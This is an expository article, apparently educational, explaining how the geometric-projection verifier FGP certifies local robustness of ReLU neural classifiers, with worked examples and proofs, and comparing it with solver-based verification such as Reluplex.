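# Certifying the local robustness of neural classifiers by geometric projection, compared with solver-based certification

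## Local robustness and the linear regions of a ReLU network

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, computes a score for each possible class, and outputs the class with the highest score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change to the input too slight to see could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction, and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case", which distinguishes them from random noise. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a panda and an altered copy that can look identical to a person, although the network names the animal correctly only in the original.

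Neural network verification tries to prove that no adversarial example exists near a given input. Most verifiers hand the problem to an optimisation or logic solver, or compute safe bounds on the network's scores. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, FGP, that measures distances to flat surfaces instead. All these methods exploit the fact that the networks they verify are made of linear pieces.

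### Robustness at a point

"Near" needs a measure of distance. For a perturbation v with coordinates v₁, …, vₙ, the ℓp norm is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, the ℓp distance is ordinary Euclidean distance. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓp ball of radius ε around x contains every input within distance ε of x. The ℓ2 ball is round and the ℓ∞ ball is a box. In an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.01, every pixel of an image can change by up to 0.01 at once, whereas in an ℓ2 ball the squared changes to all the pixels must sum to at most ε².

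Write F(x) for the class that the network assigns to x. The network is locally robust at x, for a given ε, if

for every x′, ‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

This formula does not include the true label, so a network that classifies an image of a panda as a gibbon is locally robust at that image if it assigns the label "gibbon" throughout the ball.

The robustness radius is the distance from x to the nearest input of another class:

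ρ(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ₚ : F(x′) ≠ F(x) }.

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, call ρ(x) the pointwise robustness. Knowing ρ(x) answers the yes-or-no question for every ε except possibly ε = ρ(x), where two classes tie. Finding ρ(x) with a verifier that only answers yes or no takes more work. A violation at one ε is also a violation at every larger ε, so binary search over ε can locate ρ(x) to within any chosen tolerance.

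Finding the radius by binary search takes a lot of computation. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, used the solver-based verifier Marabou to search for the radius to within 0.001 on each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network was small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Marabou found the radius within the time limit for 160 images, and for 185 when it reused information from larger values of ε. Part of the reason is that running time tends to become prohibitive close to the decision boundary, as Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, and the search converges there. Someone who only wants to know whether ε = 0.25 is safe can often avoid these hard cases.

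### What a verifier can answer

Given a network, an input and an ε, a verifier returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "robust" when an adversarial example exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a correct "robust" or "not robust". FGP is sound but incomplete, because on some inputs it returns "unknown" however long it runs.

Definitions of "complete" vary. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. By that definition, a program that looks for adversarial examples and declares the input robust when it finds none is complete, though unsound. The two-sided definition is more useful for comparing verifiers because it excludes that program.

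A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if given enough time, and in practice each run has a time limit. If a run reaches its limit without an answer, it has timed out, and the user learns no more than from an incomplete verifier that returned "unknown". The annual verification competition scores the two outcomes the same. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, each instance has its own timeout, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points.

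The usual summary of results across a test set is verified robust accuracy (VRA), the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies as robust. Fromherz and colleagues certified 86 of 100 test images as robust on one heavily regularised convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The network misclassified 59 of those 86 images, so the VRA was 0.27.

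An attack searches the ball for an adversarial example, but if it finds none, one may still exist at a point it did not try. A certificate proves that there are none anywhere in the ball. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks containing 206 planted adversarial examples, and the strong attacks used for screening found none of them.

### Activation regions

The classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(t) = max(0, t). Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, called its pre-activation. If the pre-activation is positive, the neuron is "on" and outputs that number; otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. The final layer computes the class scores without a ReLU.

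A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is enough to show the geometry. Let the pre-activations be

z₁ = x₁ + 1,

z₂ = 1 − x₂,

z₃ = 3·ReLU(z₁) − 4·ReLU(z₂) − 9,

so that neurons 1 and 2 form the first layer and neuron 3 sits in the second. At the input x = (0, 0.5) the values are 1, 0.5 and −8. Neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. That record, on-on-off, is the activation pattern of x, and the set of all inputs with the same pattern is its activation region.

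Within a region, no ReLU does anything nonlinear. A neuron that stays on passes its pre-activation through unchanged, which is multiplication by 1, and a neuron that stays off multiplies it by 0. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write this out for a network of any depth. Let Wₖ and cₖ be the weights and constants of layer k, and Dₖ the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer k that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The pre-activations of layer k are then

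z⁽ᵏ⁾ = Wₖ Dₖ₋₁ ( … W₂ D₁ (W₁x + c₁) + c₂ … ) + cₖ,

and multiplying out leaves z⁽ᵏ⁾ = Vₖx + dₖ for some fixed matrix Vₖ and vector dₖ. Every pre-activation in the network is linear in the input, up to a constant. So are the class scores.

The shape of the region follows. "Neuron u is on" now means that a linear expression in x is positive, and "neuron u is off" that it is negative. Either way the condition holds on one side of a hyperplane, the flat surface where the expression equals zero (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). A region is the intersection of these half-spaces, *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) notes, with one inequality for each hidden neuron. Half-spaces are convex and intersections of convex sets are convex, so the region is a convex polytope. Strictly, a polytope is bounded, and some regions run off to infinity; cutting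 them down to the range of valid pixel values removes the difference. The region of (0, 0.5) in the small network is

x₁ > −1, x₂ < 1, 3x₁ + 4x₂ < 10,

which has three sides and is open at the bottom.

The decision boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where their scores are equal. Inside any one linear region, both scores are linear functions of the input, so their difference is also linear. Any part of the boundary inside that region is therefore a piece of a hyperplane, and the boundary can change direction only where it crosses into another region.

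Activation regions are easy to confuse with linear regions, the larger patches on which the network computes a single linear function. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) complain that much of the literature ignores the distinction. For example, when a whole layer is off, many activation regions can merge into one linear region, which may not be convex. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several competing definitions of "linear region". Activation regions are the safer unit for a verifier because they are always convex and every input belongs to exactly one of them.

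### Finding the hyperplanes

A verifier that works region by region needs the hyperplane of every neuron, in the form aᵀx = b. The vector a is the gradient of the neuron's pre-activation with respect to the input, and this gradient is constant within the region. The verifier can compute it by backpropagation, which is more direct than multiplying out the matrices above.

Take neuron 3. Its weights on neurons 1 and 2 are 3 and −4. Both neurons are on, so both weights pass back through the ReLUs unchanged. The gradients of z₁ and z₂ with respect to the input are (1, 0) and (0, −1), which gives

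a = 3·(1, 0) − 4·(0, −1) = (3, 4).

Running the network forwards from a zero input, with the same neurons held on, gives the constant 3·1 − 4·1 − 9 = −10. Therefore z₃ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, and the hyperplane is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10.

Automatic differentiation software normally needs an input at which to evaluate a gradient. Fromherz and colleagues instead directly supply the activation pattern's ones and zeros, which the software would otherwise compute from an input. Their method can therefore compute the walls of a region without first finding a point inside it.

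Above the line x₂ = 1, neuron 2 switches off. The weight −4 no longer contributes to the gradient, which becomes (3, 0), and the constant becomes 3·1 − 9 = −6. Neuron 3's hyperplane is now the vertical line x₁ = 2. The two pieces of this hyperplane meet at (2, 1), on neuron 2's boundary. Hanin and Rolnick show more generally that, apart from exceptional choices of weights, first-layer neurons have ordinary hyperplanes, while those of deeper neurons are "bent" and can bend only where they meet the hyperplane of a neuron in an earlier layer. In *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020) describe the result as a nested arrangement, in which each layer divides the regions left by the layer before.

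### Distance to a hyperplane

How far is x from the hyperplane aᵀx′ = b? Let x′ be any point on it and let δ = x′ − x be the step that leads there. Then aᵀδ = b − aᵀx, which is a fixed number. Hölder's inequality says that

|aᵀδ| ≤ ‖a‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

and ‖·‖_q is called the dual norm of ‖·‖ₚ. Every step that reaches the hyperplane therefore has length at least |b − aᵀx| / ‖a‖_q. Some step achieves this minimum, so the distance is

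d = |b − aᵀx| / ‖a‖_q.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so the denominator is the Euclidean length of a, and the shortest step runs parallel to a, at right angles to the hyperplane. For ℓ∞ the dual is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a's coordinates. Here the shortest step moves every coordinate by the same amount d, up or down, whichever narrows the gap to b. The point where the step lands is the projection of x onto the hyperplane. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives this point in closed form for every p ≥ 1, crediting a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. The projection is unique in ℓ2 but may not be in ℓ∞, because a coordinate with weight zero in a can move by any amount up to d and the point will still land on the hyperplane at the same distance from x.

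Neuron 3's hyperplane is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10. At x = (0, 0.5), the gap b − aᵀx is 10 − 2 = 8. The ℓ2 distance from x to the hyperplane is 8/5 = 1.6, and the projection of x onto it is (0.96, 1.78). The ℓ∞ distance is 8/7, about 1.14. Computing each distance takes a dot product and a division.

### Distance to a facet

The projection of x onto the line through a facet, one of the flat sides of x's region, can land where the neuron does not switch. For example, x = (0, 0.5) lies below the line x₂ = 1. Below that line, neuron 3's boundary starts at (2, 1) and slopes down to the right, forming a facet of x's region. The projection of x onto the line through this facet is (0.96, 1.78), which is above x₂ = 1. Neuron 2 is off there and neuron 3's boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 2, so neuron 3 does not switch at the projection.

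The nearest point to x on the actual facet is its corner, (2, 1), at an ℓ2 distance of √4.25 ≈ 2.06. The ℓ∞ distance from x is 2 to the facet and 1.14 to the full hyperplane. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.8 around x crosses the dashed extension but does not touch the facet.

Because a facet is a subset of its hyperplane, the hyperplane formula gives a lower bound on the distance to the facet. A verifier that relies on this bound may include facets outside a given radius, but it will never miss one inside it. Computing the exact distance requires finding the nearest point on the hyperplane that also satisfies the region's other inequalities, which Jordan and colleagues do by solving a linear program for ℓ∞ or a quadratic program for ℓ2.

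The distance from x to the nearest of the hyperplanes that form the walls of its linear region equals the distance to the region's boundary, because a straight step to that hyperplane cannot cross another one on the way. In the example, the nearest wall is x₂ = 1, at distance 0.5, so the largest ball around x that fits inside the region has radius 0.5. Croce and colleagues use this fact to derive a simple guarantee. If the nearest decision hyperplane is no farther away than the nearest wall, its distance is the robustness radius. Otherwise, the distance to the wall is a certified lower bound on the radius. The guarantee takes little compute, but it is nearly useless for normally trained networks because their regions are so small that the nearest wall is very close to x. Certifying a ball of any practical size requires checking the regions beyond that wall.

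## Certification by projecting onto hyperplanes

A ball of useful size usually extends beyond x's activation region, so FGP searches outwards from x region by region. It works on the original network and uses closed-form distances to hyperplanes instead of a solver. Fromherz and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the drawbacks of both exact and approximate verifiers. Exact verifiers solve constraint problems, which often takes too long even on networks of moderate size. Approximate verifiers replace the network with a looser approximation that is easier to bound, so they sometimes fail to certify inputs that are robust.

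*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the decision boundary is flat within one activation region, so finding the nearest point on it has a single solution. This leaves little for a solver to do there. The difficulty of verification lies in how many regions matter and how their pieces of boundary fit together. FGP needs very little computation for the work within each region. It still has to visit the regions, but it doesn't work out how the pieces fit together, and it returns "unknown" when the answer depends on that.

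The method suits ℓ2 best. Fromherz and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2021 conference version that earlier work had been less effective for this norm. Many verifiers accept only linear constraints, which cannot describe an ℓ2 ball exactly because its boundary is curved. FGP needs only the formula for the distance to a hyperplane, which is no harder to compute in ℓ2 than in other norms.

### The search

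FGP computes the distance from x to every neuron's hyperplane and every decision boundary under the current activation pattern, and puts those within ε into a queue. With ten classes, there are nine decision boundaries per pattern, one between the predicted class and each of the others.

```
FGP(network, x, ε)
    A ← activation pattern of x
    visited ← {A}
    queue ← near(A)
    while queue is not empty
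        take an entry C, decision boundaries first
        if C is a decision boundary
            p ← projection of x onto C
            if p has another class, or two classes tie at p
                return not_robust
            else
                return unknown
        else
            B ← the pattern C came from, with C's neuron flipped
            if B is not in visited
                add B to visited
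                add near(B) to queue
    return robust

near(A)
    all decision boundaries and neuron hyperplanes under pattern A
    whose distance from x is at most ε
```

If the entry is a neuron's hyperplane, the ball may contain inputs on the far side of the hyperplane, where that neuron is in the opposite state. FGP flips the neuron's state in the pattern and checks whether the resulting pattern is in the visited set. If it isn't, FGP computes the hyperplanes for that pattern, which doesn't require an input that has the pattern.

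If the entry is a decision boundary, FGP projects x onto it and runs the network on the projection p. If the network gives p a different class from x, or a tie, p is an adversarial example. This test uses the real network, so its result holds whichever region p falls in. If p has the same class as x, it lies outside the region for which FGP computed the boundary. Another point of the boundary may still lie inside both the region and the ball, but the distance to the hyperplane is not enough to determine whether one does, so FGP returns "unknown".

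If the queue empties, FGP returns "robust". The search may take a long time, but it always ends, because a network with m hidden neurons has at most 2ᵐ patterns and FGP processes each at most once.

The implementation processes decision boundaries first because they end the search. It keeps two first-in, first-out queues, one for decision boundaries and one for the neurons' hyperplanes, and takes from the second only when the first is empty.

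Most of the work consists of matrix products, which a graphics processor can compute efficiently in bulk. The implementation takes several entries from the queue at once and computes the hyperplanes of all their regions together. Fromherz and colleagues report that a well-chosen batch size, about 10 to 100, makes the search up to twice as fast on large examples. First-layer hyperplanes are the same under every pattern, so FGP can compute their distances once at the start and store them. It has to recompute the distances for deeper layers whenever a neuron in an earlier layer flips.

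For images, every pixel value must also lie between 0 and 1 (a box constraint). The shortest step to a hyperplane can violate this constraint, for instance by lowering a pixel that is already black. A "robust" answer is still correct, because the full ball includes every valid image within ε, but a "not robust" answer requires a valid image as a counterexample. If p is outside the box, a verifier can return "unknown" or search for the nearest point that is both on the hyperplane and in the box. In ℓ2, that point has the form clip(x + λa), where "clip" limits each pixel to the range from 0 to 1, so the verifier only has to search over the single number λ.

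The box also lets the verifier skip some hyperplanes. Jordan and colleagues compute the lowest and highest values that aᵀx′ can take over the box by setting each pixel to one end of its range, according to the sign of its weight. If b is below the lowest value or above the highest, the hyperplane misses the box.

### Example A

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to produce all three answers. It has two classes, and the margin g is the score of x's class minus the score of the other:

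g(x₁, x₂) = −0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(x₂ + 3) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.6).

Let x = (0, 0), with distances in ℓ2. Neuron 1, with pre-activation x₂ + 3, is on. Neuron 2, with pre-activation x₁ − 0.6, is off. The margin is 1. The hyperplanes are the lines x₂ = −3, at distance 3, and x₁ = 0.6, at distance 0.6. Both neurons are in the first layer, so these lines are the same under every pattern, but the decision boundary is not:

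| Neuron 1, neuron 2 | Margin under this pattern | Distance from x to the line where it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| on, off | 1 + 0.5x₂ | 2 |
| on, on | 0.4 + x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.358 |
| off, on | x₁ − 1.1 | 1.1 |
| off, off | −0.5 | no such line |

At ε = 0.5, no line under the starting pattern is close enough to enter the queue; the nearest is x₁ = 0.6. FGP therefore returns "robust" after checking one region.

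At ε = 1, the line x₁ = 0.6 enters the queue. FGP flips neuron 2 and computes the hyperplanes for the on-on pattern. The decision boundary for this pattern is x₁ + 0.5x₂ = −0.4, at distance 0.4/√1.25 ≈ 0.358, so FGP adds it to the queue and processes it next. The projection of x onto this boundary is (−0.32, −0.16). Neuron 2 is off at that point and the true margin is 0.92, so the class has not changed and FGP returns "unknown".

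The correct answer is "robust". The on-on pattern applies only to the right of x₁ = 0.6, and the part of the boundary in that region starts at (0.6, −2), about 2.09 from x. FGP found the line's extension outside that region, which passes close to x but is not part of the decision boundary.

At ε = 2.5, FGP immediately queues the boundary x₂ = −2 of the starting region and tests it first. The two classes tie at the projection (0, −2), and any point just below it has the other class, so FGP returns "not robust". No boundary is closer, so the robustness radius is 2.

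### Why "robust" is a proof

Suppose that FGP returns "robust" although some point p in the ball has another class. The straight segment from x to p stays within ε of x because a ball is convex. The segment passes through finitely many activation regions, and it cannot return to one it has left because the regions are convex.

FGP visits each of these regions, starting with x's own. Suppose FGP has visited a region on the segment, and the segment leaves that region at a point z on the hyperplane of some neuron u. The distance from x to this hyperplane is at most ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, so FGP put the hyperplane in the queue. FGP returns "robust" only when the queue is empty, so it must have removed this entry, flipped u and visited the next region.

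Write i for the class of x and j for the class of p. Score i is the higher of the two at x, and score j is at least as high at p. Scores change continuously, so they tie somewhere on the segment. In the region that contains the tie, the decision boundary between i and j passes through it and is therefore within ε of x. FGP visited that region and queued the boundary. Taking a decision boundary out of the queue always leads to "not robust" or "unknown", which contradicts the assumption. (The proof in the preprint places the tie in p's own region. It may fall in an earlier one, but FGP visits that region too.)

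The argument relies on a single neuron switching at z, but a segment can also leave a region through a corner, where several neurons switch at once. In Example A, the line from the origin through (0.6, −3) switches neuron 1 off and neuron 2 on at the same point, so the patterns before and after differ in two neurons. Jordan and colleagues prove that, for all but exceptional weights, two regions that share a facet differ in exactly one neuron, but this does not rule out a crossing at a corner. Some useful networks also have exceptional weights. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) study networks used to prove the stability of control systems. Many hyperplanes meet at the origin in these networks, and they note that most programs for listing regions assume this does not happen.

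FGP handles such crossings by flipping the neurons one at a time. Suppose neurons u and v both switch at z. Their pre-activations are zero there, and a neuron with pre-activation zero outputs zero whether the pattern marks it on or off. Flipping u in the pattern therefore changes no later value at z. v's hyperplane, recomputed under the new pattern, still passes through z and so is still within ε, and FGP flips v next. The order makes no difference, and the argument extends to any number of neurons. If a and b are both zero under the new pattern, the distance formula gives 0/0, and an implementation must count the distance as zero.

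The pattern between the two flips may not correspond to any region, for example when u and v share a hyperplane, but FGP still goes through it.

### Patterns that no input realises

FGP never checks whether any input has the pattern it is about to visit, since that would need a solver. In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) note that an arbitrary pattern can impose conflicting inequalities, and that this can be common when a network has many more neurons than input dimensions. Their method finds a region's genuine neighbours by reversing one inequality and solving a linear program to check whether any point satisfies the resulting set. GeoCert, the solver-based search of Jordan and colleagues, makes a similar check. In Lim and colleagues' pseudocode for GeoCert, the search steps to a neighbour only if the face between the two regions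 is nonempty.

The omission can change the answer. Take a network with a single input and the margin

g(x) = 1 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x + 0.4),

at x = 0 with ε = 1. The margin is never below 1, so the network is robust at every ε. Both neurons are on at x = 0, and they switch at −0.5 and −0.4. Both points are within the ball, so FGP flips each neuron in turn. Flipping the neuron that switches at −0.5 gives the pattern off-on, which requires x < −0.5 and x ≥ −0.4. No number satisfies both. FGP nevertheless computes the margin that this pattern would give, 1 − (x + 0.4) = 0.6 − x, and finds a decision boundary at x = 0.6. It projects onto 0.6, where the true margin is 1.1, and returns "unknown". This follows from running the published algorithm by hand, and it happens at every ε from 0.6 upwards.

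Empty patterns cannot make FGP unsound, because they can only add boundaries to the queue, and FGP reports an adversarial example only after running the real network on it. They do weaken the claim that the method avoids over-approximation, because FGP also tests linear functions that the network does not compute for any input.

Empty patterns, which no input produces, can also take FGP a lot of time. In a network with one hidden layer, the hyperplanes are the same for every activation pattern. If m of them are within ε of x, FGP visits all 2ᵐ patterns unless a decision boundary stops it. Jordan and colleagues cite a classical result that m hyperplanes divide n-dimensional space into at most 1 + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n) regions, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. In the plane, 20 hyperplanes therefore give at most 211 regions for 1,048,576 patterns. Image classifiers have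 hundreds of input dimensions, so 20 first-layer hyperplanes need not produce any empty patterns, although the ε-ball around x may still miss most of the regions.

### When the projection misses

A projection can also have the same class as x when the ball contains an adversarial example. This happens in Example A if x is (0.7, −1) instead of the origin. The nearest point of the decision boundary is then the corner at (0.6, −2), where the flat piece x₂ = −2 meets the sloping piece x₁ + 0.5x₂ = −0.4. Its distance from x is √1.01 ≈ 1.005, so the correct answer for ε = 1.1 is "not robust". The projection onto the sloping line is (0.22, −1.24), with margin 0.38, and the projection onto the flat line is (0.7, −2), with margin 0.1. Both have the same class as x because each lies on the part of its line that is in the other piece's region. FGP therefore returns "unknown", as it did at the origin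 with ε = 1, where the network was robust.

Fromherz and colleagues offer two remedies, both switched off by default. In the full-queue variant, FGP records an inconclusive boundary and continues instead of stopping. It then returns "not robust" if a later projection is an adversarial example, or "unknown" if the queue runs out. The variant can never turn "unknown" into "robust", and it takes extra time whenever the first boundary is inconclusive. It doesn't help in either case above, because there is no adversarial example within ε = 1 of the origin, and none of the projections from (0.7, −1) is an adversarial example.

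The other remedy is to pass the doubtful region to a linear-programming solver, which makes the method complete but slower. The ℓ2 ball is not a linear constraint, so the solver needs some way to represent it. In Example A with ε = 1, a linear program that checks only whether the boundary meets the region on-on is feasible, because the two meet from (0.6, −2) downwards. Adding the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, which contains the ball, makes the program infeasible and proves that the boundary does not meet the ball in this region. In harder cases, the boundary meets the square but may still miss the ball, and an exact answer requires a quadratic program that computes the distance.

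Corners in the decision boundary limit any method of this kind that does not use a solver. Around a corner, the points at distance exactly ε from the boundary form an arc, which a certified set with flat sides cannot match exactly. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) proves that a certification method cannot be complete for piecewise-linear networks if the set of inputs it certifies always has flat sides. Leino mainly addresses certification through Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a network's scores can change, but the theorem also covers FGP. For a fixed ε, whether FGP certifies x depends only on which hyperplanes are within ε of x. Inside each activation region, these conditions are linear in x, so the certified set has flat sides.

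FGP can miss a larger share of robust points as the dimension grows. Leino considers a corner where d perpendicular boundaries meet, and the cube of side ε on the other side of the corner. Only points in the cube within ε of the corner have an adversarial example within ε. They fill 79% of the cube when d = 2 and about 0.25% when d = 10. If the network forms the corner from d hyperplanes, FGP certifies no point in the cube, because each is within ε of a boundary hyperplane, even though some are almost √d·ε from the nearest adversarial example.

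### A certified lower bound

With a small change, FGP can compute a lower bound on the robustness radius. The queue becomes a priority queue, so the program always removes the hyperplane nearest to x first. The program also keeps a number, bound, that starts at zero. Each time it removes an entry, it raises bound to that entry's distance from x if the distance is larger. When it removes a decision boundary, it stops and returns bound. If the queue runs out first, it returns ε, which here is only an upper limit on the search.

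On Example A, with the search starting from the origin and ε = 2.5, the queue initially holds neuron 2's line, at distance 0.6, and the decision boundary x₂ = −2, at distance 2. The line comes out first and `bound` becomes 0.6. Flipping neuron 2 adds the sloping decision boundary, at distance 0.358, which is now the nearest entry and comes out next. The value of `bound` stays at 0.6, and the search ends because this entry is a decision boundary. The certified radius of 0.6 is correct, but it is less than a third of the true radius, which is 2.

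Hyperplanes can thus come out of the queue at shorter distances than ones already processed, so it may not be obvious that returning the larger number is safe. Fromherz and colleagues justify it with the invariant that, throughout the loop, FGP has already visited every region closer to x than bound, and no adversarial example is closer than bound.

To see why, suppose that bound has just risen to D. Every entry still in the queue is at distance D or more, so FGP has already processed every hyperplane it queued at a smaller distance. If an adversarial example q were closer than D, the segment from x to q would cross only hyperplanes that are also closer than D. Processing them would have taken FGP through each region on the segment, up to the one where the scores tie. The decision boundary in that region is also closer than D, so FGP would have removed it from the queue and stopped before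 bound reached D.

The argument depends on taking the nearest entry first, so this variant cannot give priority to decision boundaries. If it did, in Example A it would test the boundary at distance 2 first and return 2 without checking beyond the line at 0.6, so the answer would be right only by luck.

A single run of the lower-bound variant gives the same threshold as a binary search over ε with the yes-or-no version. In Example A, this threshold is 0.6, the value at which FGP stops returning "robust". Sometimes the bound is the exact radius. This happens when the projection onto the final decision boundary is an adversarial example, because the projection lies at distance bound and no adversarial example can be closer.

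### Does hyperplane distance approximate facet distance?

All these failures arise because FGP measures the distance to a whole hyperplane when only part of it is relevant. In the 2020 preprint, Fromherz and colleagues infer that for high-dimensional inputs such as images, the distance to a hyperplane will often be close to the distance to the relevant part, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√n in n dimensions. Fromherz and colleagues also report that, in their experiments, the distance to the hyperplane was accurate enough in high dimensions to make the method practical.

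The inference is sound for the region that contains x. Suppose x is at distance d₁ from a decision boundary and d₂ from the hyperplane of some neuron. Projecting x onto the boundary moves it d₁·cos θ towards the neuron's hyperplane, where θ is the angle between the two normals. The projection crosses that hyperplane and leaves the region only if d₁·cos θ is greater than d₂. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a typical cosine is 1/28, or about 0.036. If d₁ is 1, only neurons whose hyperplanes are within about 0.036 of x are likely to put the projection outside the region.

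For a region on the far side of the neuron's hyperplane, the same fact works against FGP. The projection would now have to cross that hyperplane to land in the right region, and a step at right angles to the hyperplane's normal never gets any closer to it. If the two hyperplanes are exactly perpendicular, the nearest point that lies on the decision boundary and reaches the region is at distance

√(d₁² + d₂²).

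FGP uses d₁ as its estimate of the distance. The true distance, √(d₁² + d₂²), is only 0.5% larger when d₂ is a tenth of d₁, but 41% larger when the two are equal. Each further perpendicular hyperplane on the way adds another square under the root, so the estimate gets worse as the search moves outwards.

This also affects how many regions FGP visits. Suppose a one-layer network has 20 perpendicular hyperplanes, each at distance 0.48ε from x. A region with k neurons flipped is then 0.48ε·√k from x, which is 0.96ε for four flips and 1.07ε for five, so the ball touches only the 6,196 regions with at most four flips. But because all 20 hyperplanes are within ε of x, FGP visits all 1,048,576 regions unless a decision boundary ends the search. All of these regions are real, but more than 99% of them lie outside the ball.

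A trained network's hyperplanes are also not random. The gradient of a class score is a weighted sum of the gradients of the neurons that are on, so the normal to a decision boundary tends to align partly with the normals to those neurons' hyperplanes. If 20 neurons are on, with perpendicular gradients of equal length and output weights of equal size, the cosine between the boundary's normal and each neuron's is 1/√20, or about 0.22. That is about six times the value for random directions on MNIST, and it does not shrink as images get larger. The near-orthogonality argument is therefore a reason to expect FGP to work well close to x, but not a way to predict how often FGP will be inconclusive on a given network.

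### The ℓ∞ norm

The search and the proof don't depend on the norm, so switching FGP to ℓ∞ requires changing only the distance formula and the projection. When Fromherz and colleagues tried this, FGP's speed advantage over solvers shrank and it returned "unknown" more often than in ℓ2. They suspected that solvers do better in ℓ∞ because the problem becomes fully linear, and that hyperplane distances are a poorer approximation there.

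Another cause is that the ℓ∞ projection may not be unique. FGP tests only one nearest point on each decision boundary, and the result can depend on which one it tests. In Example A, the boundary x₂ = −2 has weight zero on x₁. Every point (t, −2) with t between −2 and 2 is at ℓ∞ distance 2 from the origin, so each is a valid projection. The true margin at (t, −2) is ReLU(t − 0.6). For t up to 0.6 the two classes tie, and the point counts as an adversarial example. For larger t the class stays the same. A program that leaves x₁ unchanged tests (0, −2) and returns "not robust", while one that increases x₁ by 2 tests (2, −2) and finds no adversarial example.

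Very small weights cause a similar problem, even though they make the projection unique. The ℓ2 projection barely moves a pixel with a very small weight, but the ℓ∞ projection moves it by the full distance. In Example A, a weight of 0.001 on x₁ would send the projection almost to (2, −2) or (−2, −2), depending on the weight's sign. Moving such pixels that far can switch neurons elsewhere in the network, which puts the projection in a region where the boundary no longer applies.

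Uneven weights seem to explain the extra "unknown" answers better than the ℓ∞ distance itself does. For two hyperplanes with independent Gaussian weights in a high-dimensional space, the ℓ∞ distance from x to their intersection is also close to √(d₁² + d₂²), so with random weights the approximation would be about as good as in ℓ2. Where weights are exactly zero, a program could test several of the nearest points, running the network once for each. But a boundary with k zero weights has a k-dimensional set of nearest points, so a few tests may still miss the adversarial ones.

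## Certification by exact solvers

At ε = 1, Example A is robust at the origin, but FGP returns "unknown". A complete method returns "robust". It never reports a robust input as non-robust, and it leaves an input undecided only if it runs out of time.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks take up less than 3 MB and were candidates to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB. A definite answer is valuable in this application because, if a verifier had returned "unknown" for some range of sensor readings, the developers could not have told whether the network was at fault or the verifier was too weak. The solver found an input on which one network's advice disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Seven of the ten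 properties tested held on every network for which the solver finished.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of an exact method almost certainly grows exponentially with the size of the network. To be practical, an exact method has to rule out most combinations of "on" and "off" units without examining them one by one.

### Reluplex: simplex with ReLUs

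A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that there are none. To verify robustness, the user enters the conditions that define an adversarial example, which are that x′ lies in the ball and that some other class scores at least as high as the class of x. If there is no solution for any other class, the network is robust at x.

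Without the ReLUs, all these conditions would be linear and the simplex method could solve them. Simplex keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable. The linear equations between the variables hold at every step, but some values may be out of bounds. The method repeatedly moves one such value back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true, which may push another value out of bounds. It stops when every value is within bounds, or when there is no solution because a value is out of bounds and no other variable can move within its own bounds in the direction that would help.

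A general SMT solver can treat each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases, but n ReLUs may then produce 2ⁿ linear problems. Reluplex instead extends the simplex algorithm. It gives each neuron two variables, b for the pre-activation and f for the output. Linear equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next one. Reluplex allows temporary violations of both the variables' bounds and the condition f = ReLU(b). Once all the values are within bounds, it picks a neuron that violates the condition and changes either b or f to match the other.

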